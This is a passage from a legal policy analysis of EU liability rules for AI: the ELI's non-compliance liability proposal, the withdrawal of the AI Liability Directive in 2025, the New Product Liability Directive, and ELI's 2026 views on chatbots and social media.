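| Breach of duty | The customer proves it, unless the court presumes it because the developer withheld evidence | The developer proves that it complied |
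| Purpose of the duty | Directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred | The customer proves that preventing such harm was one of its specific purposes |
| Effect of the breach | The court presumes that it influenced the output if this is reasonably likely | The customer proves that it specifically raised the risk; the developer may prove that the harm would have happened anyway |
| Cause of the loss | The customer proves that the output caused it | The customer proves that the defect caused it, unless the burden shifts |

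The customer gains most from the first row, because her right to compensation for a purely financial loss no longer depends on where she lives. But she also has to prove a defect, a requirement ELI left out when it described the example.

Like the job applicant rejected by biased software, she would have to persuade a court that an inaccurate or unfair system is unsafe. She could avoid this by relying on ELI's comments on the ELI Draft, where ELI wrote that a product is defective if it fails to meet the legal safety standards that apply to it. If the AI Act's rules on human oversight are safety standards, the credit-scoring system is defective because employees cannot oversee it properly, even though it could never physically hurt anyone.

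A court might not accept that, because the draft AI Act aimed to protect fundamental rights as well as safety, and a judge could decide that only some of its requirements set safety standards. A security gap in software that lets thieves steal virtual currency, ELI's earlier example of pure economic loss, is much easier to describe as a lack of safety.

The workaround also removes part of the protection that the ELI Draft gave the customer. Under the Draft, the developer had to prove that it had complied with its duties. If the defect consists of poor oversight, however, the customer has to prove the poor oversight herself, and the developer would then need to prove only that it took corrective action. ELI said that she could benefit from evidence rules very similar to those in the PLD proposal, so disclosure might have helped her find the proof.

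The customer's claim could also fail because of the purpose of the duty. In its comments on the ELI Draft, ELI had insisted that recovery for pure economic loss requires a duty clearly and specifically meant to prevent such loss. Rules on human oversight may be meant to protect people's safety and rights but not their finances. The AILD also set a condition on the duty's purpose, so the customer could have lost under either scheme.

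The most obvious party for her to sue may be the bank, whose employees failed to intervene. Like the shopping centre, the bank was only a user and not one of the "economic operators" that make or supply products, so non-compliance liability would not have applied to it. Nor would it have applied to a bank that wrote its own system and never supplied it to anyone, because the ELI Draft covered only products made available on the market. The PLD proposal did treat a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, but it did not cover pure economic loss.

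Under ELI's scheme, the customer could still have sued the bank under national fault rules, but EU law would not have helped her prove her case. Under the AILD, she could have tried to show that the bank ignored the instructions for monitoring the system or fed it irrelevant data. If it was reasonably likely that this influenced her score, the court could have presumed that it did. In a claim against the bank, she would therefore have been worse off under ELI's scheme than under the AILD.

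Suppose instead that the system marks the customer down because of her ethnic origin. In January 2022 the professors had recommended keeping harms of this kind out of any general solution. By December ELI was more open to including them, writing that lawmakers could in theory choose, as a matter of policy, to extend non-compliance liability to harm from risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. The customer would still have had to prove a lack of safety, and she would still have had no such claim against the bank. The AILD would have helped her sue either the developer or the bank, if national law provided compensation for discrimination and no employee had made the decision.

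## The debate, the withdrawal and the law since, 2023 to 2026

Several critics of the AILD, including ELI, wanted very different things. Some thought the proposal did too little for victims, while the insurance industry thought the EU did not need it.

### Other critics of the AILD

Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, called the Commission's approach half-hearted. Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Germany, wanted to replace both proposals with a single regulation on AI liability that left member states no room to deviate. One reason was that Hacker considered the contrast between the AILD's fault liability and the PLD proposal's strict liability fictional. The contrast is weak for software, because a court deciding whether a program is as safe as people can expect may well ask whether a careful developer would have designed it better.

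ELI's non-compliance liability would also have combined fault and defect in one law, but it would have covered all products, whereas Hacker's regulation was for AI. Hacker also wanted "truly strict liability" for high-risk systems that should never harm anyone, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. Only rebuttable presumptions would have applied to systems such as credit scoring, which cannot avoid harming some people because they rank people and reject some of them. This distinction addresses part of ELI's objection to treating everything classified as high-risk under the AI Act as dangerous.

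The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, wanted strict liability for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, including some they were not specifically trained for. Writing for the institute, Fernandez (2023) argued in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* that judges cannot work out how much care the developer of such a system should take, because the system's abilities change quickly, there are no accepted standards, and even experts struggle to explain why a large model produced a particular output. Under strict liability, judges would not have to decide how much care was required.

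ELI reserved strict liability for things that create a specific danger, and a general-purpose system creates none until someone puts it to a particular use. ELI was closer to Fernandez on other high-risk AI, for which Fernandez proposed fault liability with a reversed burden of proof. In its Response, ELI had considered presuming a breach of duty where victims would find one too hard to prove, but was much more reluctant to reverse the burden on causation.

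In January 2025, Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, called for the AILD to be withdrawn. It argued that the New PLD, which the EU had just adopted, already covered AI and contained similar rules on evidence, so lawmakers should wait to see how it worked. It also feared that the AILD's vague thresholds would encourage lawsuits and deter insurers from offering cover.

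Insurers have an interest in fewer claims, but the overlap with the New PLD was real for someone hurt by a defective robot, though not for someone with a claim against a bank that had used an AI system carelessly. Insurance Europe was content to leave harms outside the New PLD to national law, saying there was no proof that such harms would be central to future AI claims.

ELI also had doubts about separate rules for AI, but it proposed an alternative. It wanted EU law to cover pure economic loss and to give victims access to evidence before they sued, so it was not calling for less liability. The ELI Feedback did not ask the Commission to withdraw the AILD.

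### From revision to withdrawal

Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, paused work on the AILD until the AI Act was finished. On 24 July 2024 the Commission's staff sent governments an updated text, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It replaced "users" with "deployers", the final AI Act's term for those who use AI systems professionally. It kept the plan to ease the burden of proof first and consider stricter rules later, so it offered little to critics of that plan.

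According to the European Parliament, a study by its research service that September recommended a bigger change, extending the AILD to general-purpose AI and other software and turning it from a directive on AI into a regulation on software liability. That would have met part of ELI's objection, because software can be opaque whether or not it counts as AI, but it would not have helped victims of other opaque products, such as medicines.

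The EU adopted the New PLD on 23 October 2024, which gave opponents of the AILD a reason to wait. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* describes a lively debate in Parliament's internal market committee on 28 January 2025. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative drafting the committee's opinion, wanted to reject the AILD and study the effects of the New PLD first. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said existing law would cover every known case. Social Democrats and the radical left supported the proposal.

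Hahn was right in the sense that some national law applies to every case, but that is little help to a shopper who cannot prove why a robot swerved.

Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat in charge of the proposal in Parliament, defended it as a way to align 27 national liability laws. He wanted to go further and turn it into a regulation, but told the committee he would consider dropping it if it added no value.

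Two weeks later, on 11 February 2025, the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it planned to withdraw the AILD. The reason given in the programme's annex was "No foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission added that it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

Civil society organisations objected on 7 April in CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025). They asked the Commission to start work immediately on new AI liability rules, which should at least include liability without fault. They pointed out that the New PLD gives victims no claim against a bank, insurer or public body that uses another company's AI system, and does not cover discrimination. They also argued that liability rules do not burden companies before a product reaches the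 market, because the rules apply only once someone suffers harm. That is mostly true, though a careful company would buy insurance and keep better records in advance.

In May the internal market committee called the AILD premature and unnecessary, and asked the legal affairs committee to propose its rejection. The legal affairs committee had commissioned a study from Andrea Bertolini, the law professor who, with Episcopo, had criticised the Expert Group. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), published on 24 July, recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator responsible to the victim: the company that controls the system and profits from it. The operator could then pass the cost along the supply chain.

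Bertolini opposed simply withdrawing the AILD, but thought adopting it unchanged would be even worse. In Bertolini's view, either would leave victims and companies with different national laws, and a weak directive would also make a better one harder to adopt. Bertolini's second choice was a fault rule written specifically for high-risk AI.

Like ELI, Bertolini found the AILD too complex, but he drew the opposite conclusion about special rules for AI. Product liability compensates people only when a product is unsafe, which should be rare in a heavily regulated market. Autonomous systems, however, may cause harm even when carefully designed. If a high-risk robot with no defect injured the shopper and nobody had made a mistake, she would get compensation under Bertolini's plan but not under ELI's.

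The Commission formally withdrew the AILD in October 2025, in a notice published in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October.

### Why the Commission gave up

The Commission's explanation that there was "no foreseeable agreement" is plausible. Parliament was divided, and Insurance Europe observed that governments had fought during the PLD negotiations to keep control of their liability laws. But the explanation was a forecast, made before Parliament had voted on the proposal. Voss was due to publish a draft report in June 2025, with votes to follow in early 2026, and Poland, which held the Council presidency, had expressed interest in continuing.

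Voss blamed lobbying, telling IAPP that big technology companies were terrified of liability and that the Commission had "caved" to them. Insurance Europe had asked for withdrawal only weeks before the decision, and CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, welcomed it. Parts of industry therefore wanted the outcome, but this does not prove that they brought it about. The Commission was also promising simpler rules and less red tape, which made it easier to grant such requests.

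American pressure may also have contributed. US Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation at an AI summit in Paris shortly before the work programme came out. In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone thought that US opposition might have influenced the Commission, but that the AILD's future had not looked promising even before the summit. One speech that week is unlikely to have changed a programme for the whole year, although the Commission may already have known the US government's views. The political split and the push for simpler rules explain the decision better.

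There is no evidence that ELI influenced the withdrawal. The Commission did not mention ELI in its published reason, and neither did the politicians quoted by Agence Europe. ELI's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) claims that ELI's work "visibly inspired and informed" the PLD proposal and the New PLD, but makes no such claim about the end of the AILD.

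### ELI's requests and the New PLD

The final text of the New PLD, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), contains several things ELI had asked for in the ELI Feedback. This is consistent with ELI's claim of influence but does not prove it, since lawmakers could have reached the same answers on their own.

| ELI's request | New PLD |
|---|---|
| State whether software sold by subscription is a product | Granted: Article 4 lists software, and the preamble includes software supplied as a service |
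| Let victims obtain evidence before they sue | Refused: Article 9 helps only claimants in court proceedings, but leaves national rules on earlier disclosure in place |
| Clarify the presumption for cases of "excessive difficulties" | Partly granted in Article 10 |
| Let member states keep laws that deny producers the defence for undiscoverable defects | Granted in Article 18 |
| Compensate for leaks of data | Refused: Article 6 covers only destruction or corruption of data |
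| Set evidence rules for claims between companies | Refused: Article 14 leaves these claims to national law |
| Add non-compliance liability | Refused |

The shopper still has to sue the robot's developer before she can see its records, unless her country's own law allows earlier disclosure. The judge can then make the developer present its evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which helps when the evidence is a mass of software logs. The developer can also ask her for relevant evidence.

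The presumption became easier to use. A claimant who faces excessive difficulties must show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The final text drops the requirement for "sufficiently relevant evidence" of this, a phrase ELI had found hard to reconcile with mere likelihood, and the separate requirement to show that the product contributed to the damage. A 55% chance of a defect is therefore more likely to be enough, although the directive sets no percentage. Courts must consider all the relevant circumstances, but the article still does not specify whether these include the claimant's own resources.

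ELI had warned that the PLD proposal would force Finland, France, Luxembourg and Spain to introduce or extend the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. Article 18 of the adopted directive removes that problem. It also lets countries deny the defence for specific categories of product where the public interest justifies it.

The New PLD moved further from what ELI wanted on claims between companies. It lets a manufacturer agree by contract not to recover money from a small company that supplied defective software. Under such a contract, the robot's manufacturer may have to bear the whole loss if the company that supplied the navigation software is small enough.

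Member states must write the New PLD into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 PLD continues to govern older ones. A robot that went into use in 2025 therefore remains under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2028.

### Claims left to national law

The New PLD does not affect claims that rest on something other than a defective product. Without the AILD or non-compliance liability, victims of AI depend mainly on national fault rules, unless a contract or a special national regime helps them, when they have:

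- a claim against a company or public body that only used the AI system, such as the shopping centre or the bank;
- a purely financial loss, such as the cost of a wrongly refused loan or of bad advice from investment software;
- harm from discrimination or manipulation that did not injure their health or damage their property or data;
- a loss suffered by a company, or damage to property used only for work;
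- a claim in which the producer proves that nobody could have discovered the defect.

Commentators disagree about how much these people lost when the AILD was withdrawn. Peter Craddock, a lawyer quoted by IAPP, said that victims of discrimination still have national remedies, and that differences between national regimes do not usually make outcomes massively different. Frattone thought that outcomes vary significantly, and that the withdrawal hurt victims more than businesses. Companies would have needed experts on each country's liability law even with the AILD, because it would have changed only the rules of proof, whereas victims would have gained better access to evidence. National law can limit that access. In 2014, for example, Germany's highest civil court protected a credit-scoring formula as a trade secret.

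Frattone also thought that the AILD's exclusion for human decisions based on AI advice might have mattered less than its wording suggested. In a case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice had taken a broad view of what counts as an automated decision. Frattone argued that courts could have followed that ruling and ignored the human step where an AI system's output had largely shaped the decision, but since the AILD was withdrawn, no court can now settle the question.

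### Chatbots and social media

In June 2026 ELI published a supplement to the ELI Draft on whether the New PLD covers social media, AI chatbots and similar services. Lawsuits in the United States prompted the same seven professors to write it. A jury in Los Angeles had found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn users. In another case, parents claim that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide.

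The New PLD covers software, including software that runs on the provider's servers, but not services as such. To tell the two apart, the European Law Institute (ELI) tentatively suggests asking who is really using the software. Someone who drives her own car uses a product, while someone who takes a taxi buys a service from a company that uses one. ELI would consider who chose the software, who decides when to run it, who gives it instructions or data, and who first checks the result.

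ELI concludes that a companion chatbot is clearly a product, because the consumer decides to open it, types the messages and reads the answers. This conclusion fits the test, but a chatbot is less like a private car than ELI's comparison implies. ELI justifies product liability by the gap between a product's release and its use, which lets manufacturers remove defects beforehand. That gap is smaller when the software stays on the provider's servers and the provider can keep changing it.

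Social media are harder to classify because the platform decides which posts to show. If a platform is a service, ELI sees two other ways to hold it liable. One relies on *Veedfald*, a 2001 case about a defective fluid that a hospital made for a transplant. The Court of Justice applied product liability even though the fluid was part of a medical service. By analogy, a platform that writes its own software for selecting posts could be liable as that software's manufacturer. ELI warns that the court might reject the analogy because the software and the service are closely interwoven. If the court accepted it, many digital services would come under product liability, but only where the provider developed the software or had it developed.

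The other way is to treat the platform's app as a product and the service behind it as a component of it. ELI wonders whether this is "too far-fetched".

Information alone does not count as a product under the New PLD. In one of ELI's examples, a user with a skin disease finds a post recommending a horseradish poultice for eight hours, when the author meant eight minutes. The platform is not liable under the directive for just displaying the post, but it could be liable if its AI wrote the recipe, or if faulty training made the system pick the dangerous version over several correct ones.

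A victim must also prove a defect or rely on a presumption of one. ELI points out that software errors are constant and largely unavoidable, so courts will have to decide how much safety the public can expect while the technology changes fast. Fernandez's objection to fault liability therefore applies to ELI's preferred regime too, because judges still have to set a standard that nobody has agreed on.

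The harm must be of a kind that the New PLD covers, which includes medically recognised psychological damage but not anxiety below that level. Causation may be the greatest obstacle in suicide cases, because the immediate cause is the victim's own act and bullying or other pressures may have contributed. The New PLD's presumptions can help, but whether the link between the chatbot and the death is close enough depends on national law.

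ELI does not present its reading as definitive. It reports that speakers at its July 2026 webinar expected such cases to reach national courts and the Court of Justice. Victims can also sue for negligence under national law, and ELI suggests that a breach of the AI Act or of the EU's rules for online platforms could support such a claim. Non-compliance liability was ELI's attempt to harmonise such claims.
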